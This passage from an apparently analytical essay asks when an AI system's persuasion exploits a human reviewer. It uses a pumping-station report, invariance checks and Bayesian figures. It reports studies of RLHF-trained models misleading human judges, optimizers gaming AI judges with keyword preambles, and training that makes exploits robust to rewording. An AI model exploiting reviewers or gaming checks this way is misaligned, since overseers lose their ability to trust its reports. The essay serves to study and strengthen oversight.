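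The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. People commonly regard all three as manipulation, even though they happen in plain view. Similarly, a report could include an open warning that the reviewer's colleagues would blame her for the next outage, without giving her any information about the pumps. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would then cover graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and the good suit someone wears to a job interview.

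The fabricated report raises a different problem. According to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), deception always circumvents a person's rational decision-making and so carries a high level of "process harm". This view rightly condemns the fabricated report even though its conclusion is true. But a reviewer who reads about an accident at a similar station and infers that hers is at risk is reasoning well. The lie works through her reasoning, so a definition of exploits that required bypassing it would exclude the most effective lies.

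Massimo Renzo's account avoids this difficulty. He holds that manipulation uses a person's capacity to respond to reasons. On his view, it can lead her to do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The fabricated report fits this description. Moti Gorin similarly defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

Both definitions require an intention, which an optimizer may not have. The clerk who submits the best-liked of fifty drafts doesn't mean to mislead anybody, and it is disputed whether an AI system can intend anything. Michael Klenk instead counts someone as a manipulator if he disregards whether his method reveals reasons to the other person. The clerk's search fits that description because it selects whichever draft is liked best, and it would still fit if that draft were completely honest. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative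 AI* (2026) makes the related point that it is hard to distinguish AI that assists from AI that deceives when both use the same means.

Claudia Mills comes closer to a usable distinction when she writes that a manipulator treats reasons as tools, so a bad reason may serve him as well as a good one. If so, one way to recognize an exploit is to ask what other verdicts the same tool could have produced.

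### Whether the same means could have won the opposite verdict

The equal-force test checks whether the same persuasive means would have won the judge over to the opposite conclusion. *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki page on the LessWrong forum, traces the underlying idea to Scott Alexander's essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. A symmetric weapon works equally well for either side, while an asymmetric one inherently works better for one side. Alexander gives logical debate as an example of an asymmetric weapon, because under ideal conditions it favours whoever is right. He contrasts it with narrative, rhetoric and violence.

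A method of persuasion that works equally well for true and false conclusions makes approval uninformative. Suppose half of the conclusions an AI system argues for are true, and its method wins a reviewer's approval 90 percent of the time whether they are true or not. A conclusion she approves is then still only 50 percent likely to be true. If another method wins her approval for 80 percent of true conclusions and 20 percent of false ones, a conclusion she approves is 80 percent likely to be true. Her verdicts could be equally stable under rewording with either method.

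Both imaginary reports are exploits under this test. Someone arguing for repair could have described three stations that lasted and left out the failures, or invented a neighbouring utility with a perfect record. The test's main attraction is that the official who applies it doesn't need to know which conclusion is right.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model could raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts. In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for and fell by 12.1 points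 among those who heard the case against, a difference in size that could be due to chance. An automated fact-checker rated 91 percent of the theories false, so on average the model led people away from the truth about as effectively as towards it. However, 16 percent of those who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for.

In another experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 11.0 when it argued against it. The model didn't promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, but its effect was weaker even when it complied. So conversations full of apparent facts moved belief about equally in both directions, while those limited to accurate claims favoured the truth. The result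 of the test depends on how one describes the means of persuasion, and there is no rule for choosing the right description.

Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, the case for the theory raised belief by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues think the model emphasized suggestive facts and omitted context, as the selective report does. Different people heard each side, so the results describe groups, and the study did not test whether the new beliefs survived rewording.

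Some legitimate means of persuasion also have equal force for true and false conclusions. Clear prose and readable charts would help a case for repair as much as a case for replacement. A reviewer who trusts the utility's chief engineer would accept his signature on either recommendation, and rightly so if he signs only what he has checked. His signature is equally persuasive on both, but it is more likely to appear under the true one. An optimizer that could attach the signature to any draft would break this connection between the signature and the truth. The test must therefore consider when a means is used as well as how strongly it persuades.

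Other means of persuasion have no bearing on the truth and still pass, because they work in only one direction. A report that plays on the reviewer's taste for new equipment, for example, could never have won her approval for a repair. An optimizer can find tastes like this without anyone intending it. To catch such means, we have to keep the conclusion, change the facts, and ask whether the same means would have won approval for replacing a station in good condition. If the reviewer likes new equipment, she would approve that too.

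An optimizer whose inputs passed this second version in every case would not be evading anything. If its reports won approval only when the station needed replacing, approval would be excellent evidence that replacement was needed. The danger is that the inputs pass in the cases someone thought to test and fail in others.

### What the judge would say if she knew

Under the disclosure standard, a verdict is exploited if the judge would withdraw it on learning how the input was selected. The standard needs no answer key, applies to values as well as facts, and gives nobody else the right to overrule her. It also classifies the imaginary reports correctly, since a reviewer who learned about the thirty missing stations or the invented accident would presumably withdraw her approval.

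It works less well when the disclosure is more general. If she learns only that the report was the best-liked of fifty drafts, she can't tell whether to withdraw her approval, because a sound report could have the same history. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes "extreme transparency" as a safeguard, under which publishers of AI-generated content would disclose the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. This would expose a prompt that asked for alarming stories, but not a model that had learned in training which facts to leave out.

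People can also know how something influenced them and still stand by the result. Nagging works on people who know they are being nagged, and most of the inconsistent raters in the ground-beef experiment kept their ratings after seeing both labels side by side. Costello and colleagues had more success undoing the influence of conversations that promoted a theory. They told participants that the model had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the rebuttal gave people new information about the theory, so the result doesn't show what disclosure would have done alone.

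An optimizer could also test its drafts on readers who already know about the selection, and keep the drafts those readers still approve. Disclosure would then be another condition the exploit has to survive, like rewording.

### A better-informed judge

One can ask what the judge would think in better circumstances, rather than what she thinks now. Tarsney calls an AI system's statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. These definitions cover true statements that mislead, and they apply whether or not AI systems have intentions.

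Tarsney has another reason for appealing to what people would endorse instead of to the truth. An AI system that aimed only to give people correct beliefs might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that they rightly concluded that vaccines are generally safe, and he doesn't want a definition that permits this. He keeps the conditions only semi-ideal so that researchers could approximate them and see what people believe.

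With the records of all thirty-three stations and a month to study them, the reviewer would reject the selective report's conclusion. She would still endorse the fabricated report's conclusion, because the full information would include the corrosion. On Tarsney's definition, the fabricated report deceives her about the accident but not about the station. That may be enough for a city that cares only about this decision, but it shouldn't be for one that has to decide how far to trust the next report from the same source, because the invented accident would have persuaded her even if the station had been sound.

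Somebody also has to choose and arrange "all the relevant information", and if an AI system does it, the original problem returns. People who reflect carefully also may not all reach the same conclusion. *On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses a related view, that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. He finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity in this view, and doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard. As an example of indeterminacy, a month with the utility's repair crews and a month with families who struggle to pay their bills could leave a reviewer equally well informed but with different views of what reliability is worth. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

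### Questions of value

Much of what looks like disagreement about values is disagreement about facts. How often the station would fail and what each failure would cost are questions with right answers, and an invented accident distorts the reviewer's estimates whatever she cares about. She can also misjudge what serves the city's existing aims, for example by adding up the costs wrongly. The remaining question, how much weight to give reliability against savings, may have no right answer.

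Suppose the reviewer first gives reliability a weight of two, which in the earlier scoring example makes repair the better option by half a point. For a year, an AI system sends her accurate reports that dwell on the misery of outages. She comes to give reliability a weight of three, which makes replacement better by half a point, and she now approves replacement however the question is worded. She may well stand by that choice after learning how the system chose its topics, and a month of reflection won't change her mind if she reflects with the new weight. Reports about unpaid bills might have moved her the other way, but people also learn what matters to them from vivid and one-sided experience, and nobody calls all of that exploitation.

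Armstrong and Mindermann model this situation in an appendix. An AI system can leave a person alone or change her behaviour so that it serves a different reward function. Her later behaviour is equally consistent with her rationally pursuing new values and with the system having overridden her old ones. They propose to detect overriding by measuring regret, which is how far her behaviour falls short of the best she could have done by her true reward function. To calculate the reviewer's regret, somebody must first decide which weight is really hers. Approving replacement has a regret of half a point under the old weight and none under the new one, under which choosing repair would have a regret of half a point.

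To decide, the city could write down its weights before the AI system produces anything and treat any verdict that departs from them as suspect. That would guard against slow changes of this kind, but it would also cast suspicion on a reviewer who lived through a serious outage and learned that reliability mattered more than she had thought. The deflationary reply still mostly holds for the choice of weights itself.

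### A working standard and its costs

For questions of fact, the most useful standard combines the unknown truth with the equal-force test. From here on, a stable verdict counts as exploited if whatever produced it would have done so about as easily had the verdict been wrong. The selective and fabricated reports both meet this standard, as does a report that appeals to the reviewer's taste for new equipment. An honest but mistaken report does not, as long as different records would have led the reviewer to a different verdict.

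This standard depends on what would have happened in other cases, so a single approval can't show whether it is met. An investigator needs many cases, including some with known answers, and must still decide how to describe the means, which remains difficult. The standard is also a matter of degree. If a method wins approval for 80 percent of true conclusions and 60 percent of false ones, approval raises the probability that a conclusion is true only from 50 to 57 percent. Any line between weak evidence and an exploit will therefore be somewhat arbitrary.

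The standard will sometimes classify a correct verdict as an exploit. If the city threw out the approval that the fabricated report won, it might keep a station with failing foundations. It would do better to treat the approval as no evidence either way and commission a survey. On questions of value, the standard applies only relative to weights that somebody fixed in advance, so a claim that an AI system exploited the reviewer's values is always partly a claim about which of her values should count.

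## What happens when an AI is optimized against a judge who uses these checks?

How strong the evidence from a passed invariance check is depends on how the output was produced, even if the reviewer applies the check the same way every time. A pass is good evidence when the optimizer had no contact with the check. It is weaker evidence when somebody picked the output from many drafts that passed, and it can be almost no evidence when training rewarded an AI system for passing.

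Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose the utility's reviewer has approved 1,000 outputs of an AI system, of which 900 are sound, 90 are fragile exploits and 10 are framing-robust exploits. The utility then runs an invariance check on each approval. Sound outputs and framing-robust exploits both pass 95 percent of the time, rather than always, because people's judgments vary slightly. Fragile exploits pass 20 percent of the time.

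### A check the optimizer never met

The check works well if it played no part in making the outputs. On average, 855 sound outputs pass, along with 18 fragile exploits and 9.5 framing-robust ones. Exploits fall from 10 percent of approvals before the check to 3.1 percent of the outputs that pass it (27.5 of 882.5). Nearly all of the gain comes from removing fragile exploits, so the framing-robust share of exploits rises from a tenth to about a third.

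Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of sound to exploited after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | exploited).

The odds before the check are 9 to 1. Exploits as a group pass 27.5 percent of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.275, or about 3.5, raising them to 31 to 1.

Discarding AI systems that fail a check and training new ones does not weaken the check. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this point about tests of whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. In the post's example, 10 percent of the systems that developers know how to train are aligned, and a test passes 90 percent of the aligned systems and 10 percent of the others. Developers who keep training new systems until one passes get an aligned one half the time, however many attempts they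 need.

This holds only if each attempt is a fresh draw. Suppose a clerk may hand in the same report up to five times until it passes, and the reviewer's readings are independent of each other. A fragile exploit then gets through with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, and exploited reports make up 7.3 percent of those that pass instead of 3.1 percent.

### Choosing the best of many drafts that pass

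Suppose the clerk generates 50 drafts from the same mix, discards those that fail the check, and submits the remaining draft that the reviewer scores highest. The result depends on how exploits score compared with sound work. If they score the same on average, choosing by score is like choosing at random, and the submitted draft is an exploit about 3 percent of the time.

If every exploit outscores every sound draft, the submitted draft will be an exploit whenever at least one exploit passes the check. Each draft has a 2.75 percent chance of being an exploit that passes, so the chance of at least one among the 50 is 1 − 0.9725^50, or 75 percent. A more moderate assumption is that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that exploits average 1 point more than sound drafts. The submitted draft is then an exploit about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent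 without the check. The check still prevents most of the damage, but a city that relied on the 3.1 percent figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

Selection can also help the city. If exploits average 1 point less than sound drafts, they win well under 1 percent of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a uniform bias, such as the +3 in the earlier example, is also harmless here. The harm comes from a bias that favours some drafts over others and survives the check.

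### Training that rewards passing

Training changes what the AI system produces. Suppose developers reward it whenever the reviewer approves an output and the approval holds across all the versions. A fragile exploit earns the reward a fifth of the time, while sound outputs and framing-robust exploits earn it almost always, so fragile exploits become rarer. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the system replaces them with sound outputs or with framing-robust exploits.

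If training only makes each kind of output more or less common according to how often it passes, the share of exploits falls to 1.1 percent, which is lower than the check achieves as a filter. Sound outputs and framing-robust exploits pass equally often, so they stay in the ratio 900 to 10 while the fragile exploits disappear, leaving 10 exploits in every 910 outputs.

The bad result occurs if the system learns to make its exploits robust to changes in framing instead of replacing them with sound work. Suppose the mix becomes 900 sound outputs, 10 fragile exploits and 90 framing-robust ones, while the pass rates for each kind stay the same.

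| Illustrative figures | Sound | Fragile | Framing-robust | Overall pass rate | Exploited share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, before training on the check | 900 | 90 | 10 | | |
| Of these, passing | 855 | 18 | 9.5 | 88% | 3.1% |
| Approved, after training on the check | 900 | 10 | 90 | | |
| Of these, passing | 855 | 2 | 85.5 | 94% | 9.3% |

The check now lowers the exploited share only from 10 to 9.3 percent. The overall pass rate has risen from 88 to 94 percent, which the utility could easily mistake for an improvement in the reports, although the number of sound reports has not changed.

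The expected result depends on how hard it is to turn a fragile exploit into one that survives reframing. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* assumes that the corresponding step is easy, so that a small adjustment can make any misaligned system that fails the test pass it while remaining misaligned. Training on the test would then probably leave the share of aligned systems at 10 percent, though the post describes this as a guess about how training behaves, not a mathematical result.

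A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can also change how many systems are good before the test is applied. In terms of Bayes' rule, training can shrink the multiplier but raise the odds before the check by more than enough to compensate. In the utility's case, suppose that nine out of ten exploits are framing-robust after training. Exploits would still make up a smaller share of passes than the original 3.1 percent if training had also cut them from 100 per 1,000 approvals to 33 or fewer. Neither post offers measurements, and nobody can infer the number of exploits from the pass rate.

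The pass rates also depend on which outputs were tested. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on people's preferences, notes that a judge's accuracy on outputs from before training does not guarantee accuracy on the different outputs that training produces. In the table, exploits as a group pass 27.5 percent of the time before training and 87.5 percent after it. A utility that kept using the pass rate it measured before training would miss this increase.

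Keeping the check out of training helps, but is hard to keep up for long. If the utility publishes which reports failed, the people who prepare them will drop the methods that fail and keep the ones that pass. After a few years, the check will have shaped the reports much as training would have, even if no one intended it.

### Why nobody has to intend it

None of these processes requires an AI system that wants to deceive or knows that the reviewer has a weakness. Wahi notes that keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that used an automatic optimizer to revise an AI system's written instructions. The AI judge that marked the system's explanations gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer arrived at instructions that made the system open every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. The share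 of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. That exploit would probably have been fragile, since a paraphrase could remove the keywords. But if the judge had paraphrased each explanation before marking it, the optimizer would still have revised the instructions and kept what scored well, searching for something that paraphrase left intact.

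Selection can have the same effect on honest people. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated a community of laboratories that never cheat. Laboratories that publish more train more students and find more imitators, so their methods spread. Careless methods yield publishable positive results faster than careful ones, so they eventually took over and the share of false findings rose. Replicating published claims slowed the decline but did not stop it. The model is only an analogy, but it shows that the effect can arise when methods differ, some win more approval, and those methods get copied.

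Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems that do safety research for humans to review. Training on the reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they reliably notice but not the ones they reliably miss, and it favours missed mistakes that make the work look better. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the systems are not secretly working against their developers. They expect the problem on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The pumping station forecast seems to be such a task.

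By the same reasoning, if a reviewer uses invariance checks and her approval counts only when it holds across versions, the remaining errors will tend to be ones she approves in every version. There may still be fewer errors overall, since if training goes well, all the remaining exploits are framing-robust but there are far fewer of them. Bowkis and colleagues, however, think AI research may contain more errors after review than human research does, partly because AI systems may make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to, and partly because optimization may keep making errors harder to spot. They support this with argument and examples rather than measurement, and they say that many of the errors current systems make are relatively easy to catch.

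### Whether such exploits exist, and what they cost to find

The selective report with its thirty missing stations shows that an exploit can, in principle, survive changes in framing. It is harder to know how common such exploits are and how much searching it takes to find one.

Image recognition offers a precedent. Researchers had found that images altered to fool a classifier often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed, which suggested that systems outside the laboratory might be safe. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) then optimized each image to fool the classifier on average across many random rotations, scalings, shifts and brightness changes, instead of in a single view. They altered 1,000 images, each to make the classifier assign it to a randomly chosen category. Across 1,000 new random views of each image,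 the classifier gave the chosen category 96.4 percent of the time on average. They also printed a plastic turtle with an altered surface, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits the method with opening up research on physical objects that fool classifiers.

Athalye and colleagues could only approximate real cameras, lighting and printing inks, but the approximation was good enough, so an optimizer may not need to know the exact rewordings the utility will use. They also found that withstanding a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the image, so adding conditions to a check does make it harder to beat. The comparison with people is loose, because the program could calculate how each pixel affected the classifier's answer, and no one can calculate how wording, order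 and mood affect a reviewer's judgment.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. Rephrasing solutions or making them wordier changed the scores of two such judges by less than 0.1 in most cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then trained a small language model on competition problems with only a judge's score as its reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4 percent of the answers were correct, and the researchers attributed about 43 percent of the gain to style. The experiment shows that a judge can be steady under rewording and still be easy to exploit. However, the rewording tests used ordinary solutions from an existing collection, so they leave open whether the high-scoring wrong solutions would have kept their scores when rephrased.

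Some judges were easier to exploit than others. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues had a program search for a string of up to 100 words and symbols that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. One small judge's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and small changes to the string did not undo the effect. A larger judge from the same family went only from 0.29 to 0.35, and a third judge's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But resisting this search did not mean the third judge could resist other exploits. Training against it led the model to write solutions with so little content that they contained almost no errors.

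When a clerk picks from drafts, rarer exploits take more drafts to find. If one draft in a hundred is a framing-robust exploit, about 300 drafts give a 95 percent chance of at least one. If one in a million is, it takes about three million. Picking the best of n drafts can make any particular draft at most n times as likely to appear as it was before. Training has no such limit, and Wahi notes that it can bring within practical reach outputs that a system would almost never have produced.

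When the judges are human, readings cost more than drafts. Testing 300 drafts in eight versions each takes 2,400 readings, and few organizations will pay experts for that many. Developers therefore usually train against an AI judge that imitates human verdicts. Many exploits that fool the AI judge will not fool people. How well exploits carry over to people has to be tested with trained AI persuaders, because it can't be inferred from the turtle or the mathematics judges.

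### Whether exploits beat honest work

Selection favours exploits only if they win more approval than honest work or are easier to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that ordinary training can produce this result. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's approval, usually through an AI judge that imitates it. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program. After training, their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the AI judge, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. On the story questions, with one AI judge, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent.

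A later re-examination casts doubt on how far this result applies to training in general. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that the model could not have worked out the answer in some 86 to 88 percent of cases. The AI judge did not see the story at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the judge could not reward it for doing so, which left persuasive argument as nearly all it could learn.

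When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used a newer model and gave both it and the AI judge the full story, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent, and the judge's scores rose too. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but scores no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the change of model also made a difference. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limit on information was deliberate, since human judges often lack full information too.

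That defence is a weak account of normal training, but it describes the pumping station rather well. The reviewer cannot see the next thirty years, and the AI system may not be able to forecast them. Training favours exploits when the system cannot do the work honestly or the judge cannot recognize honest work. When an honest answer is available and the judge can recognize it, training on her approval can improve the work.

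Research on scientific incentives has a similar exchange. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) answered the bleak simulation with a model in which laboratories can put effort into theory to find hypotheses that are more likely to be true. With that option available, competition for publications could favour good science, so whether selection favours exploits depends on what other strategies are available.

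### When a check that can be beaten is still worth having

A check that makes the judge harder to exploit may still be worth the effort of running it, even if some exploits get through.

Experiments with AI judges give the reply some support. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained an AI judge to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. They then used it to pick the best of 64 answers and, in another test, to train a model on answers picked that way. A separate AI model, rather than people, compared the results with those from an ordinary judge and preferred the steadier judge's answers in up to 59 percent of cases. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied AI judges that score robots' actions. It found that averaging a judge's scores over several paraphrases of the instruction reduced its errors, and that training it to be steady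 made it more accurate. So steadiness can help even under optimization, at least when the optimization is as mild as picking from 64 answers.

The reply is strongest when a check makes honest work the easier way to win approval. Suppose a contractor can get a report approved by spending 200 hours on a proper engineering study, or by having an AI system write drafts without a study and trying them on test readers, who take an hour per reading. If one such draft in ten wins approval, he needs about 10 hours of reading. If the utility accepts only approvals that hold across eight versions, and one draft in a hundred passes, he needs up to 800 hours, and the study becomes the easier route. But if an AI judge can replace the test readers at a hundredth of the cost, the search costs at most as much as 8 hours of their reading, and the check no longer protects the city. The reply also fails if no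 study could settle the question, because the contractor then has no honest alternative.

The check's effect also depends on what the city does with a pass. Even in the bad result of training, 9.3 percent of accepted approvals are exploits with the check, compared with 10 percent without it. But if the utility used to commission an independent survey that caught half of the exploited approvals and never rejected a sound one, only 5.3 percent of accepted approvals would be exploits with the survey and no check. If the utility then drops the survey because the pass rate is rising, and relies on the check alone, that share rises to 9.3 percent.

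## Do appeals to identity and motivated reasoning keep their force under rewording?

An optimizer rewarded for approvals that hold in every version has to find something that every version contains. One candidate is a statement about who supports the recommendation. Suppose the pumping-station report mentions that the engineers' institute the reviewer has belonged to for twenty years favours replacement, while a property developers' lobby favours repair. A colleague who rewrites the report faithfully can reword or move these two facts, but he has to keep them. The reviewer's loyalty to the institute also doesn't depend on how well she slept, so she will still feel it when she rereads the report.

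A report can also appeal to what she would like to be true. If she argued for replacement three years ago and lost, a report that proves her right will appeal to her however it is worded.

An appeal can remain in a reworded text but lose its effect on the reader, so this argument needs evidence. The main experiments mostly compared people who saw an appeal with people who did not, or compared people with opposite loyalties. They seldom showed the same person one appeal worded in several ways.

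### Wanting a particular conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal that can influence how people reason. People with an accuracy goal want to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular one. Most people now use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning with a directional goal. For example, a student who hopes to do well may recall more of her past successes than her failures and conclude that she will succeed.

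Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They don't realize that the search is biased, and that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they would have remembered different facts and might have justified the opposite view.

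On this account, an invariance check could catch motivated reasoning in two ways. First, what the judge wants may change between judgments. A reviewer who favours replacement because she quarrelled with a repair contractor on Monday may not care by the following month, but one who has wanted vindication for three years will still want it. Second, a rewording may make the contrary evidence so plain that the judge can no longer build a respectable case for the conclusion she prefers.

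Pressure to be accurate might also help. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. Time pressure made such biases worse. But the participants in these experiments had no reason to prefer one conclusion over another, so the results don't show that a calmer or more careful state of mind would overcome a desire to reach a particular conclusion.

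Group loyalty can supply such a goal. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, describe "identity-protective cognition", a tendency to interpret evidence to fit the position of a group whose moral outlook one shares. They argue that this can make sense for an individual. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose her friends' trust by holding the wrong one.

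Kahan and colleagues add that the conditions for this are rare, because few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. A pumping station would normally be neutral too, unless a party had campaigned over it. Unlike the citizen in their argument, the reviewer gives a verdict that affects the city, so she has a stronger reason to get the answer right, though perhaps not strong enough if her colleagues have already taken sides.

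### A party's name on a welfare policy

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) is the best-known demonstration that an endorsement can outweigh content. Cohen recruited American students with strong political views and kept 72 in the first analysis. Each read what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed state welfare policy. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance, food stamps and help with housing, for up to eight years. In the stringent version, the family received $250 a month and partial insurance, for a lifetime maximum of eighteen months. Each version was more extreme than nearly every real programme of the time.

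The report also said that, in the House of Representatives, either 95 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse. The students then rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave an average of 5.46 to policies that Democrats supported and 3.15 to those that Republicans supported. Conservatives gave an average of 5.49 when Republicans supported the policy and 2.69 when Democrats did. Whether the policy was generous or stringent did not make the ratings of liberals and conservatives diverge at all.

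The students could tell the policies apart. In a second study, of 54 liberals, those who saw no endorsement rated the generous policy 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. Those who saw endorsements rated a stringent policy backed by Democrats 5.00 and a generous one backed by Republicans 3.20. In a third study, conservatives saw both policies side by side. They preferred the stringent policy when there were no endorsements, but preferred the generous one when Republicans backed it and Democrats backed the stringent one. These conservatives remembered as many details and listed as many thoughts with the endorsements as without, so they apparently did more than look for the party's name.

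The endorsement seems to have changed how students understood the policy. In a fourth study, 49 liberals read about a job training programme and wrote editorials that they believed would reach policymakers. Without an endorsement, 76 percent wrote in favour. When they read that Democrats opposed the programme, 71 percent wrote against it. The share whose editorials mostly described the programme as harsh, for instance as pushing people into menial work, rose from 16 to 54 percent.

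In the first study, students rated their party's views at 3.25 out of 7 as an influence on their opinion, and the details of the proposal at 5.71. In the fourth, participants thought lawmakers' positions influenced other Democrats (5.24) and Republicans (5.61) much more than themselves (3.43). So asking the reviewer whether the institute's support swayed her would probably not reveal much.

Cohen partly varied the wording. In the first studies, the reports backed up each endorsement with quotations from politicians, so the students might have been responding to the rhetoric. He ran a follow-up with 29 liberals in which the report gave only the level of party support. Democratic opposition still lowered ratings of the generous policy from 5.20 to 4.07. In the fourth study, he compared a report that argued from general principles with one that cited scientific evidence. He found no difference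 in how much the endorsement changed opinions, but with 49 participants he could easily have missed one.

These comparisons suggest that the effect doesn't depend on one set of phrases, but each student saw only one version. Cohen did not test whether the endorsement's position in the report mattered. He also measured opinions only once, in the same session, so the results don't show whether those opinions would have lasted a week.

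There is better evidence that the loyalty itself lasts. Cohen chose his participants from a survey taken earlier in the term (three to six weeks earlier for the fourth study), and their answers still predicted how they responded to the endorsements. Over a longer period, Morris (2020) reported in *Donald Trump changed the GOP. But has he weakened it?* that most Americans who were Republicans or Democrats in 2016 had stuck with their party.

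### Reading data about guns

Kahan and colleagues tested whether loyalty also affects how people read numbers. They gave each of 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study. Some saw results on whether a skin cream made rashes better or worse, and others saw results on whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The tables were hard to read correctly because the biggest number suggested the wrong answer, and people had to compare proportions instead. Overall, 59 percent answered incorrectly.

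Politics made no meaningful difference with the skin cream. With the gun ban, people did better when the correct answer suited their side. The statistical model's estimate of this gap was 45 percentage points (±14) among people who were good with numbers and 25 points (±10) among those who were less good. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when the obvious reading goes against their side and accepting that reading when it doesn't.

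Later studies have mostly failed to find this pattern, so there is less reason to worry that hiring more numerate reviewers would make the problem worse. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested it on five contentious issues with a large sample randomly selected to represent American adults. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists four other studies that did not find the effect, although one by Strömbäck and others did.

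The simpler bias, in which people read the tables more accurately when the results agree with their politics, has held up much better. Stagnaro and colleagues found it, and so did *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, which also failed to find the numeracy pattern. In that study, numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct but unwelcome reading when the researchers made them consider competing interpretations first. Numerate reviewers therefore seem to be an advantage, even if they are not immune to the bias.

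A meta-analysis by Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2019), *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. The experiments measured whether people judged the same kind of information more favourably when it supported their own political side. The average correlation was 0.245, a difference of about half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, so the two sides were about equally biased.

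Neither the gun experiment nor the meta-analysis was an invariance check. Kahan and colleagues kept the numbers in place and swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. This is closer to a sensitivity check, and people's answers followed the data less well when the data were unwelcome. Nobody read the same result in different words, in a different order or on a different day. The meta-analysis covers many topics and scripts, so the bias is unlikely to depend on one phrasing, but it compared welcome with unwelcome content on the assumption that wording, order and state would not matter.

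### A restatement that reduced the bias

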